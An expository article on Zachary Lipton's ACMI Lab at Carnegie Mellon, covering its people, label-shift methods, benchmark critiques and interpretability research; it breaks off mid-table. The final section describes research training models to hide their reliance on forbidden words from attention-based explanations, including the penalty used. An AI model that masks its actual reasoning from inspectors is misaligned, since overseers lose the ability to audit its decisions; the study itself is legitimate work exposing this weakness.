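# Zachary Lipton's ACMI Lab at Carnegie Mellon: history, people and research

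## The lab's founding, name and members

The Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence (ACMI) Lab is a research group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist who played jazz saxophone before he became an academic, directs the lab. The lab describes its subject on GitHub as "machine learning, its social impacts, and applications to healthcare".

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which programs get better at a task as they take in more data. Lipton made roughly this distinction on Compass Datacenters' February 2021 podcast *The Uses and Ethics of AI*. He used "artificial intelligence" to also cover programs like Deep Blue, the computer that played Garry Kasparov at chess. He described Deep Blue as a feat of efficient search with no data involved.

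In the most common kind of machine learning, researchers collect examples along with the right answers, which are called labels. The examples might be chest X-rays that doctors have marked "pneumonia" or "clear". The model is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the model's answers match the labels on most of the examples. Because a model can do well on its training examples by largely memorising them, researchers then test it on examples that were not used in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many groups use to score and compare their models.

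A good test score is evidence of how a model will perform on new examples of the same kind, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on anything else. If the hospital buys a different X-ray machine, or a new disease appears that looks a little like pneumonia, the error rate may jump even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Much of the lab's work starts from this problem.

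### Lipton's route to Carnegie Mellon

Lipton grew up in a suburb of New York and earned a degree in economics and mathematics at Columbia. He then mostly played music until he fell ill. He told Compass Datacenters that he decided to do a doctorate before he had chosen a field, and that he had barely programmed in seven years when the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) admitted him. His business-school profile, Carnegie Mellon University's *Zachary Chase Lipton*, dates the Columbia degree to 2007, a master's degree at San Diego to 2015 and the doctorate in computer science to 2017. Before he finished the doctorate, he also worked in industry. DeepAI's *Zachary C Lipton* lists Microsoft Research in Bangalore in 2014, Amazon in 2015 and Microsoft again in 2016.

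By April 2017 Lipton had been hired but had not started. InfoQ's *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* (2017) called him an "incoming assistant professor" at Carnegie Mellon. *Zachary Lipton*, an entry on The Org, a site that collects companies' organisation charts, gives his start date as January 2018. That is plausible, since he was listing Carnegie Mellon as his affiliation on papers by July 2018, but The Org is the only source for the month.

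Lipton's first post at Carnegie Mellon was a joint appointment in the Tepper School of Business and the Machine Learning Department, as CBC News reported in February 2020 in a story that ExpertFile lists. His full title was BP Junior Chair Assistant Professor of Operations Research and Machine Learning. Operations research is the mathematics of decisions such as scheduling and allocation. Carnegie Council's *Zachary Lipton* gives this title alongside a podcast from December 2020, and the Compass host used it two months later. The Org also lists affiliations with Heinz College, the university's school of public policy, and with the programme in societal computing.

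Carnegie Mellon University's *Zachary Lipton* now lists him as Raj Reddy Associate Professor of Machine Learning, with no mention of operations research. The promotion came after 13 October 2022, when The Gradient Podcast's *Zachary Lipton* (2022) still introduced him as an assistant professor. It may have come much later, since an April 2024 copy of his business-school profile also has the old title, though universities are often slow to update such pages. Lipton is also chief technology officer and chief scientist of Abridge, a medical software company.

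### What "approximately correct" means

The lab's founding date is hard to pin down. The earliest known dated use of its name is in the Compass podcast, which Raymond Hawkins recorded on 23 February 2021. The group was active earlier, possibly under another name, since Lipton was publishing with his doctoral student Divyansh Kaushik in 2018. On the podcast, Hawkins asked Lipton where "approximately correct" came from, and Lipton gave three answers.

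The first is a pun on a term from learning theory, "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The idea is that nobody who learns from a finite sample can be certain of finding the best possible model. What a learner can sometimes have is a guarantee that, with high probability, the model it ends up with is close to the best one. As a formula:

P( err(h) ≤ err(h\*) + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

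Here h is the model that training produces, h\* is the best model in the family under consideration, and err is the chance of a mistake on a new example. "Approximately" refers to ε, the small amount by which h's error may exceed that of h\*. "Probably" refers to δ, the small chance that the sample is so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.

How much data does that take? If the family contains N candidate models, and training picks the one with the fewest mistakes on the sample, then this many examples are enough:

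m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2N/δ)

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a single candidate's error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−mε²/2), where m is the sample size. Multiplying this by N covers all the candidates, and m must be large enough to make the result no more than δ. If no candidate is off by more than ε/2, the one that looks best on the sample has a true error rate within ε of the lowest. With a thousand candidates, ε of 0.05 and δ of 0.01, this requires about 9,800 examples, and halving ε quadruples that number.

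The argument assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Under distribution shift they don't, and the guarantee fails however large m is. This limitation matters for the rest of the lab's work. Lipton told Hawkins that he is not at core a theorist, but that some of his students lean much more towards theory.

His second meaning is looser: people very often use machine learning as a not-quite-right solution that gets the job done, and the benefits of scale may outweigh the ways in which they have misframed the problem. On social media, for example, no one knows how to specify what a person ought to see, so a company trains a model to predict what that person will click on and ranks posts by that prediction. Even if the predictions are very accurate, they also determine whose posts get an audience, though nobody framed the task that way. His other example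 was criminal justice, which he has worked on with Alexandra Chouldechova and her student Riccardo Fogliato. There, a model uses facts about a defendant, such as the number of past offences, to produce a risk score for the judge. Lipton had raised the general concern a year earlier, when he told CBC News that "not every problem is a prediction problem".

The third meaning concerns writing. It bothered Lipton that public writing about science so seldom dealt honestly with uncertainty and the gaps in what researchers know. He said this was on his mind when he started his blog, which is also called Approximately Correct.

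### The blog

The blog is much the older of the two. Lipton recalled starting it around the time he worked at Microsoft Research, and his last stint there was in 2016. Luo's 1cademy entry for *The Foundations of Algorithmic Bias* preserves the original address of one early post, which contains the date 7 November 2016. That is more than four years before the podcast, and before Lipton had a lab.

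That post, *The foundations of algorithmic bias* (Lipton, 2016), began with examples from ordinary life: millions of people waking up and checking a Facebook feed arranged by an algorithm, job applicants whose chances might depend on matching software, and the roughly 12 million arrests a year after which a computer might score the person arrested. One of the blog's stated purposes was to discuss the social effects of machine learning. The other was to fill a gap, because Lipton thought too few academics had the interest or talent to write for the public and too few journalists had the technical background to report the research faithfully.

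Lipton developed the complaint in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* (2017), which he wrote as a doctoral candidate. When he blogged for the data-science site KDnuggets, his articles on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) drew about ten times as many readers as his other pieces. He argued that such demand rewards people who write about the subject without understanding it. He promised further posts on "AI influencers", futurists, the failures of the press and the dangers of misinformation, chiefly that voters and politicians cannot argue sensibly about systems they do not understand.

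One commenter told Lipton that he was exaggerating the problem, because journalists already distinguished narrow AI from general AI, and that neither he nor anyone else had any idea how far off general AI was. Lipton replied that bad coverage far outweighed good, and compared it with the press's failure to explain the derivatives market before the financial crash. He did not address the point about how far off general AI was. When another reader asked what harm the coverage did, he answered that people worried about sentient machines and overlooked discrimination by algorithms, lost jobs and feeds designed to attract clicks. He had examples of poor coverage but no count of it, so his claim of an "epidemic" remained an impression.

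### "Troubling Trends"

In July 2018 he and Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, made a similar complaint about their own profession. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) named four bad habits in machine learning papers. They presented the paper at a set of debates at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, and *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, published it in June 2019.

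One habit Lipton and Steinhardt criticised was presenting speculation as explanation. Their example was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. Its inventors credited its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the inventors had never defined the term precisely enough for the claim to be true or false, but later papers repeated it as fact.

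Some researchers also fail to find out where an improvement came from. For example, researchers had published a series of new designs for language models, each with a better score than the last. When another team tuned all the designs with equal care, a plain model of a type from 1997 scored best, so the gains had come from the tuning. The usual check is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time and see whether the score drops.

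"Mathiness" is their word for mathematics that impresses without clarifying. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method, included a theorem stating that the method converges on convex problems, which are bowl-shaped and have a single lowest point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem had little to do with the paper's real subject. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong.

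The last problem is loose language. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension", a high score suggests that the model understood the text, however it got that score. Researchers may also reuse an established technical term, such as "deconvolution", for a different operation.

The best reply came from people who had read drafts, and Lipton and Steinhardt printed it. Models learn faster from many quick, noisy steps than from a few precise ones, and a research field may too. The 2012 paper that set off the deep learning boom combined several tricks without ablations, and some turned out to be unnecessary. But the experiments were expensive and the result was very important, so probably no one would have wanted the paper delayed for ablations.

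Probably not, but this justifies only one of the four habits. Skipping an ablation saves time and computing power, but researchers need no more of either to label a guess as a guess or leave out an irrelevant theorem.

The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the paper on his blog in September 2019. According to a note in *pAI/MSc* (2026), he wrote about hype, the word "provably" and papers that read like advertisements. *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) offers a different diagnosis. It argues that most experimental work in the field is exploratory, which is legitimate, but that researchers present it as the test of a hypothesis they held in advance. After they have tried a dozen variants of a method, a statistical test on the best one means little.

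Similar complaints have continued since "Troubling Trends". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, want conferences to create a separate track for corrections. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) describes a "complexity premium", by which reviewers take elaborate models and intricate theory as signs of depth. Both are opinion papers, as "Troubling Trends" was. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) provides measurements from about 2.8 million preprints and 24,772 papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. It reports that NeurIPS titles have become denser with acronyms and abstracts harder to parse, and that the conference has grown about fiftyfold since 1987. Hard prose is related to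 Lipton and Steinhardt's four faults but isn't one of them, so the measurements support their general worry without testing their specific charges.

### Research areas and courses

The ACMI Lab's *Research Topics* page has six headings: causality, deep learning, fairness and accountability, healthcare, natural language processing, and robustness. The lab jokingly describes deep learning as "adding more layers and adjusting the learning rates for victory and glory", but under fairness it describes the effect of machine learning on social systems as a primary focus. The healthcare entry mentions recent work on the coronavirus, so the list probably dates from the early 2020s.

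The papers listed in Lipton's business-school profile illustrate what the headings cover. Under causality, Shantanu Gupta, Lipton and David Childers studied how to estimate the effect of an action efficiently by choosing which variables to observe. Jonathon Byrd and Lipton asked whether weighting some training examples more than others, a standard statistical correction, has any effect in deep learning. Fogliato, Chouldechova and others examined whether arrests are a fair stand-in for violent offences, which matters because risk-score models are trained on arrest records. Other papers examine why the death rate among COVID-19 patients fell and how languages interfere with each other inside a multilingual model. "Failing Loudly" compares methods for detecting distribution shift.

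The lab's teaching follows the same interests. On GitHub, the ACMI Lab shares materials for three Carnegie Mellon courses: "The Art of the Paper", "Philosophical Foundations of Machine Intelligence" and one on robustness and adaptivity under shift. Lipton has also taught the department's course 10701 with Henry Chai. In their autumn 2023 lecture *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the two opened by showing students columns of numbers and jokingly asking, "Are these vectors fair?" Numbers aren't fair or unfair until somebody uses them to decide something. The lecture went on to a real case of the misframed problem in Lipton's second meaning, an algorithm that used spending on patients as a measure of how ill they were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier.

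### Members and collaborators

A copy of the ACMI Lab members' page from 30 November 2025 lists 15 doctoral students, seven master's students and 18 former members. These figures are probably some years out of date, because the page still places former members at "Twitter" and "Facebook", names that both companies had dropped by then. The former members went to technology companies, universities and, in one case, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation. The lab's doctoral students have included Saurabh Garg, Danish Pruthi and Pratyush Maini, as well as Kaushik.

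Lipton often co-advises students with another professor. Jennifer Hsia works on distribution shift and on learning from experts' feedback, and ACMI Lab's *Jennifer Hsia* lists Aarti Singh as her other adviser. Michael Feffer's second adviser is Hoda Heidari, who studies the social side of machine learning, according to MIT IDSS's *Hoda Heidari*. ACMI Lab's *Zachary Novack* lists Lipton and Simon DeDeo as advisers to Novack, an undergraduate.

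Sina Fazelpour is a less certain case. He is a philosopher who wrote about algorithmic fairness with Lipton and with David Danks, who was then in Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department, and all three co-wrote one paper. Fazelpour had moved to Northeastern University by the time he and Danks published *Algorithmic bias* (2021), a survey of the sources of bias. The lab's page lists a former member who is an assistant professor of philosophy and computer science at Northeastern. Lipton and Danks may well have supervised Fazelpour jointly, but shared papers don't prove it.

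The ACMI Lab's list of papers, printed under Lipton's biography and running to 2024, shows which colleagues the lab works with most often. The statistician Sivaraman Balakrishnan appears nine times, mostly on work about distribution shift. Graham Neubig, who works on language, and Jeffrey Bigham, who works on how people use computers, appear five times each. Chouldechova, Heidari and Jeremy Weiss, a collaborator on the medical papers, appear three times each. The most frequent co-author from outside Carnegie Mellon is Julian McAuley of UCSD, with six papers, the earliest from the year Lipton finished his doctorate there. The list is incomplete. *Zachary C. Lipton*, an entry in an online bibliography, includes at least 191 papers from 2014 to 2025, the latest from August 2025, on how to use imperfect synthetic data in statistical estimates.

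## Saurabh Garg and Divyansh Kaushik: changing data and flawed benchmarks

In label shift, classes become more or less common, but the examples within each class look the same. When flu season begins, for example, a clinic sees more flu, but each case looks much as it did in the summer. Label shift is one of the few kinds of distribution shift that researchers can correct without collecting new labels. Lipton published a way to do this in 2018, and his student Saurabh Garg later studied what happens when the method's assumptions are only roughly true. Divyansh Kaushik, another of Lipton's students, worked on language, where models often score well by using patterns that have little to do with the task.

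### Label shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) starts with the example of a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it flags 5% of patients. The true share probably differs from 5%, because the detector misses some sick patients and flags some healthy ones.

To find the true share, they first run the detector on old patients whose diagnoses they know, and put the results in a table, C. Each entry is the fraction of all old patients who got a particular prediction and had a particular diagnosis. Then they run the detector on the new patients, whose diagnoses they don't know, and record the fraction who get each prediction. These fractions are μ. Finally they solve

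C w = μ

for w, which holds one weight per class: how many times as common that class is now as it was before. This works because, if sick patients look the same as they used to, the detector flags the same proportion of them. Three times as many sick patients means three times as many correct flags.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of the old patients, and a test flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Then 8% of all old patients are sick and flagged, 9% are healthy and flagged, 2% are sick and missed, and 81% are healthy and cleared. If the test now flags 31% of new patients, the equations are

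0.08 w(sick) + 0.09 w(healthy) = 0.31
0.02 w(sick) + 0.81 w(healthy) = 0.69

The solution is 3 for the sick and about 0.78 for the healthy. So 3 × 10% = 30% of the new patients are sick, and the other 70% are healthy.

The weights also change the probability that a flagged patient is sick. Among the old patients, 8 of every 17 people flagged were sick, or 47%. Among the new ones, it is 24 of every 31, or 77%, so a doctor who relied on the old figure would underestimate the risk. To correct the model itself, Lipton and colleagues retrain it on the old examples, counting each mistake w times.

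All this rests on three assumptions. The examples within each class must look as they did before. Every class in the new data must also appear in the old data, since no weight can scale up a class from zero. And C must be invertible, which for this test just means that it flags sick and healthy people at different rates. The model doesn't have to be accurate, though a poor one needs more data. With high probability,

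‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where ŵ is the estimate, n and m are the numbers of old and new examples, k is the number of classes and c is a constant. The term σ is small when the model has trouble telling some classes apart, and the possible error then grows quickly.

After submitting the paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had described a similar estimator in 1966. The paper added error bounds and a demonstration on images, where a leading rival method became too slow beyond about 8,000 examples.

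The estimate can be wrong if the disease itself now looks different. Suppose a new variant has appeared and the test catches only half of the sick, while still flagging 10% of the healthy. If it flags 31% of patients, then 52.5% of them are sick, because 0.525 × 0.5 + 0.475 × 0.1 = 0.31. But the table C still comes from the old patients, so the equations still give 30%. Nobody could discover the error from the flags alone. If the clinic also has X-rays, Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check, which is to weight the old X-rays by w and test whether, as a group, they resemble the new ones. A mismatch too large to be chance suggests that something other than the class proportions has changed.

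### Predicting accuracy without labels

Garg studied computer science at IIT Bombay, spent a year at Samsung in South Korea and started a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in autumn 2019, according to Garg's website. Lipton and Sivaraman Balakrishnan were co-advisers. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Saurabh Garg* lists a 2024 doctorate with the thesis "Robust Machine Learning: Detection, Evaluation and Adaptation Under Distribution Shift".

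A hospital that can't correct its model may still want to know how often the model is wrong. One approach is to estimate the model's accuracy from its average confidence, so 90% average confidence predicts 90% accuracy. But neural networks' confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues use a confidence cutoff instead. Suppose a model gets 90% of the old examples right. They find the confidence level that 90% of all the old examples exceed, say 0.7. If 75% of the new, unlabelled examples exceed 0.7, they estimate the model's accuracy on the new data at 75%.

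This very simple method worked well in many of their tests. On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best variant's estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. Two other methods, averaging the model's confidence and counting how often two separately trained models disagree, were each off by about 6 points. The method did much worse when the new data contained subgroups that were missing from training, such as when a model learned a broad category from some kinds of animal and was then tested on others. On four such datasets the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, and an error of 18 points is too large for a hospital to rely on. The rival methods did even worse on these datasets.

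Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift, as the disease test illustrates. Under pure label shift, the test misses 20% of the sick, who are 30% of patients, and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, who are 70%. It is wrong for 13% of patients, so its accuracy is 87%. Under covariate shift, the clinic sees more people of the kind who get flagged, but flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to be sick as before. In that case 53% of flagged patients are healthy and 2.4% of the others are sick, so the accuracy is about 82%. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, with 31% of patients flagged, so any method that gives the right answer for one gives the wrong answer for the other.

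So the confidence cutoff must also depend on an assumption, even if its users never state it. Garg and colleagues looked for that assumption in a toy problem with one reliable feature and one spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but may not in new data. The cutoff estimates accuracy correctly however strong or weak the spurious correlation becomes in the new data. But if the reliable feature's values cover a narrower range than before, the estimate is too high.

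### RLSbench

Label shift rarely occurs without other changes in the data. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive tests changed, but so did the treatments, the ages of the people infected and the virus itself. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) built *RLSbench*, a benchmark for such mixed cases, which they call relaxed label shift. In these cases, the class proportions can change by any amount, while the examples within each class change only modestly.

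They used 14 datasets, including photographs, satellite images, tumour slides, online comments and hospital records, each with data from several sources. The class proportions hardly differed between sources, so the researchers changed them artificially, with shifts ranging from none to severe. This produced 560 pairs of old and new data, on which they trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 popular domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled new data to adjust a model. Some of these methods train the network to represent old and new examples similarly, and others have the model label the new examples and then train on those labels.

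The methods often beat an ordinary model trained only on the old data when the class proportions stayed about the same, but nearly all of them did worse than that model when the proportions changed most severely. This makes sense for the methods that train a model to represent old and new data similarly. If the new data contain three times as many sick patients, the easiest way to make the two datasets match is to represent some sick patients as healthy.

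Garg and colleagues then added two corrections. During training, they sampled equal numbers from every class, using the model's guesses as labels for the new data. Afterwards, they multiplied the model's score for each class by an estimate of how common that class now is, and rescaled the scores. The estimate came from label-shift methods like the one from 2018, although those methods' main assumption no longer quite held. The corrections often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the class proportions had changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when the proportions had stayed the same. They also beat methods that other researchers had designed for this mixed problem.

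No single method was best everywhere. For text, the ordinary model with only its final scores corrected did best. Results also depended on how researchers decided when to stop training. Using labels from the new data to decide raised accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables of records. Those labels are supposed to be unavailable, so researchers who used them without saying so could report a sizeable improvement that no hospital would get. The changes in class proportions were artificial, so I would trust RLSbench more on which methods fail than on how much the corrections would help in a real clinic.

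In 2023 Garg interned at Apple, where he worked on updating CLIP, a model that connects images with text, as new data arrive. His website has no updates after October of that year, when he was still a student, and the genealogy entry lists no employer after his doctorate.

### Reading tests that need little reading

Kaushik's early work was about models that score well for the wrong reasons, even when the data have not changed. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) examined five popular benchmarks in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. They trained existing models with either the questions shuffled or the passages scrambled, so that only the other was useful.

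On bAbI, a set of 20 tasks built from computer-generated stories, models given only the passage scored above 50% on 14 tasks. On one task, a model given only the question scored 91%, against 93% with both. The Children's Book Test gives a model 20 sentences from a book and asks for the word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one network scored 55.7% without the passage and 52.5% with it. On Who-did-What, which uses news articles, a model given only the passage scored 52.2%, compared with 67% for the full task.

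Removing the question or the passage lowered scores more on two other benchmarks. On a set of questions about CNN articles, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 38.3% without the question and 25.6% without the passage. On SQuAD, where a model copies its answer from a Wikipedia passage, a score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the passage.

Some of these comparisons are less striking than they look. The network that did better on verbs without the passage was weak, scoring only 35% on missing names even when given both the passage and the question. A stronger network scored 74.9% on names, and 50.6% without the passage. SQuAD's very low question-only score is also partly due to its format, because a model has to copy its answer from the passage. Neither objection undermines Kaushik and Lipton's main recommendation, which was that anyone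 who publishes such a benchmark should report how well a model does with the question alone and with the passage alone. They suspected that researchers had a reason not to, since an unflattering result might make the paper harder to publish.

### Edited data

Kaushik next tried to remove such patterns from the training data. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Eduard Hovy (a language researcher then at Carnegie Mellon) and Lipton hired people online to edit film reviews. The editors had to turn a negative review into a positive one, or the reverse, while keeping it coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. One of them changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8. The resulting counterfactually augmented data pairs training examples with copies edited just enough to change the correct label.

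Adding the edited reviews should help because it balances how often a word appears under each label. If "horror" appears in 80 negative reviews and 20 positive ones, a model will learn that the word is a bad sign, although plenty of people like horror films. Editors have no reason to remove the word, so each review gains a copy that keeps "horror" but has the opposite label. The word then appears in 100 reviews of each kind and no longer helps predict the label.

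The experiment used 1,707 original reviews for training and an edited copy of each. A total of 713 people worked on the project, which also covered a second task, and their pay came to $10,778. Here are the accuracies for an older kind of network, an LSTM, and for BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large body of text:

| Training data | LSTM, original reviews | LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
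|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The LSTM trained on original reviews did little better than chance on the edited ones. BERT lost only about 5 points, so the problem may well be even smaller for the far larger models of 2026.

The model in the last row had twice as much training data, but Kaushik and colleagues also made the fair comparison, with 3,400 original reviews. On Amazon product reviews, which neither model had trained on, BERT scored 85.1% with the edited data and 80% with the same amount of ordinary data. It also gained about 4 points on Yelp and on Twitter. On the original kind of film review, it scored slightly lower with the edited data, at 88.5% instead of 90.2%.

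The second task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. An LSTM that saw only the second sentence got 69% right, about twice what guessing would give, which means its wording alone was enough to predict many of the answers. After training on a mix of original and edited pairs, the LSTM got 44%. Kaushik, Hovy, Lipton and Amrith Setlur later offered a causal account of why editing helps in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020).

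However, the 2019 paper had not tested its inference models on text from a new source. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) did so in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, and the advantage disappeared. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did no better when trained on 8,300 of Kaushik's original and edited pairs than when trained on 8,300 ordinary ones. On sentences with an irrelevant negation added, the model trained on the edited data did worse than one trained on just the 1,700 original pairs. A likely reason is that the edited data was less varied. Edited copies repeat most of their wording, and the edited set contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one. If editing a sentence takes as long as writing a new one, as earlier work had found, there seems to be little reason to pay for the edits.

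Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a deeper problem, which is that the procedure can't distinguish a word that doesn't matter from one that the editor happened to leave alone. An editor can make the statement "two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking", or by changing "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, "two" appears equally often with both labels, and the model learns to ignore numbers just as it learned to ignore "horror".

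Joshi and He confirmed this with real edits. A model trained on examples in which editors had only inserted words scored 55% on examples with negation edits, compared with 69% for a model trained on ordinary data. In their simplified mathematical version, editing does more harm than good unless the edited features carry at least about 77% of the reliable signal, which is a demanding condition. In Kaushik's own project, when two people edited the same film review, their changes overlapped by only about a quarter. More varied edits did help in Joshi and He's tests.

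Other researchers used machines to produce varied edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) dropped the rule that edits should be minimal. *CREST* (2023) tested its generated edits on film reviews. Human edits improved accuracy on every outside dataset, and generated edits equal to just 4% of the reviews helped more. When generated edits equalled 85% of the reviews, accuracy on outside data had started to fall, though it rose again when every review had a generated copy. The original finding about reviews has therefore held up fairly well, but it doesn't extend to language tasks in general, and more editing isn't reliably better.

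### Questions written to fool a model

Another popular idea was to have people write questions that a model gets wrong, and then train models on those questions. Earlier studies had found that models trained this way became harder to fool. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial to see whether the models also became better at answering ordinary questions.

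The study involved 984 people, of whom 741 wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to try to fool BERT, to try to fool ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model involved. All the writers worked from the same pool of Wikipedia passages and earned 75 cents for five questions. Those trying to fool a model got another 15 cents for each success. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000. Because the assignment was random, differences between the sets of questions can be attributed to how people were asked to write them rather than to who wrote them.

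Training on the adversarial questions helped with other adversarial questions, and RoBERTa gained roughly 6 to 10 percentage points on three such test sets. But on 12 other datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. For BERT, it was significantly better on 9 of the 12, and by more than 10 points on 6 of those. On biomedical questions, for example, BERT gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it. Adding the adversarial questions to an existing training set narrowed the gap but didn't give the adversarial questions a clear advantage.

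The kinds of questions people wrote may explain this. People paid to fool BERT wrote fewer questions about dates and people, which it probably handled well, and more that required working with numbers. In one test set, 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary questions. Training on such a set gives a model an unrepresentative sample of what people ask. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT made this worse. Training on a random sample of everything the adversarial writers produced generally gave better results.

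### Kaushik's move into policy

Kaushik finished his doctorate in 2022, according to *Divyansh Kaushik*, a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University alumni profile. He went to the Federation of American Scientists, where GovConWire lists him as associate director for emerging technologies and national security. His work on Capitol Hill covered defence, science and immigration. In *Divyansh Kaushik at the 2023 FAS Public Service Awards*, the federation credits him with a key role in setting up a congressional caucus on graduate research and now describes him as a former senior fellow.

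In June 2024 Beacon Global Strategies (2024), a Washington advisory firm, announced that it was hiring Kaushik as a vice president. Narotam Sekhsaria Foundation's *Divyansh Kaushik*, a profile by the charity that helped pay for his master's degree, still gave him that title in a July 2026 copy. Beacon Global Strategies' *Dr Divyansh Kaushik* still listed him among the staff that September. He advises technology companies on national security questions about AI and semiconductors, and has testified before Congress on competition with China and on building AI infrastructure faster.

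## Danish Pruthi and Pratyush Maini: explanations and training data

While still at San Diego, Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers kept calling their models "interpretable" without defining the word, and that they meant several different things by it. His student Danish Pruthi later tested whether people can rely on the explanations that come with a model's answers. Pratyush Maini, another student, studied what models retain from their training data and whether it can be removed.

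### What "interpretable" means

Some researchers wanted a model they could trust, or one that would work in a new setting. Others hoped to discover causes in nature, to get more information than a prediction alone, or to check for discrimination. Lipton thought people ask for an interpretation when accuracy on test examples leaves out something they care about. One of his examples was a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get less of it, and their risk would no longer be lower.

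He then distinguished transparent models from explanations added afterwards. A model can be transparent because a person could work through all its calculations, because each of its parts has a plain meaning, or because mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution. An explanation added afterwards, such as a written reason, a set of highlighted words or a similar past case, does not change the model. People offer only explanations added afterwards. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can check them against the workings of the doctor's brain.

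A linear model can be hard to understand, even though it only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Lipton agreed that mathematicians understand the training of linear models better than that of neural networks. But nobody can keep thousands of inputs in mind, and even a single weight can mislead. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people are vaccinated against flu, and 20% of them catch it, compared with 30% of the unvaccinated. Among 1,000 young people, 200 are vaccinated, and 2% of them catch flu, compared with 4% of the unvaccinated. The vaccinated do better in both groups. But if the model doesn't include age, vaccination appears to raise the risk, because 16.4% of all vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 9.2% of the unvaccinated.

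This shows that linear models aren't always easier to understand, and Lipton claimed only that. A linear model with ten familiar inputs is still much easier to check than a large network. Lipton conceded that linear models had the better record in studying the natural world.

He also warned that explanations added afterwards could be plausible but false, especially if developers optimise them to satisfy people. He compared this to university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has sometimes disguised racial discrimination.

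### Hiding the words a model uses

Pruthi, who finished his doctorate in 2021 with Lipton and Graham Neubig as co-advisers, tested that warning in an experiment on attention weights. These are the numbers inside some language models that set how much each word contributes to a computation. They add up to 1, and researchers often display them as highlighting over the text, as if they showed which words led to the answer.

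Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention weight. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as "she" and "Mr", and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = −λ · log(1 − a)

Here a is the share of attention on the forbidden words, and λ scales the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is about 4.6 when the forbidden words get 99% of the attention, 0.7 when they get half, and zero when they get none. The penalty applies only to the attention weights, so the model can still learn to use the words in some other way.

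The researchers chose tasks on which models need the forbidden words to do well. One was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies. Most of the surgeons were men, and the researchers made the imbalance worse by removing nine-tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians. Another was to identify the gender of people in Wikipedia biographies, where the labels came from the pronouns themselves. In the third, a film review came with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review was forbidden. The fourth was to predict from reference letters whether a graduate school had accepted the student, with the student's rank and percentile forbidden. These are the results for BERT with λ at 0.1:

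| Task | Accuracy with forbidden words removed | Accuracy, ordinary training | Attention on forbidden words, ordinary training | Accuracy with penalty | Attention on forbidden words with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
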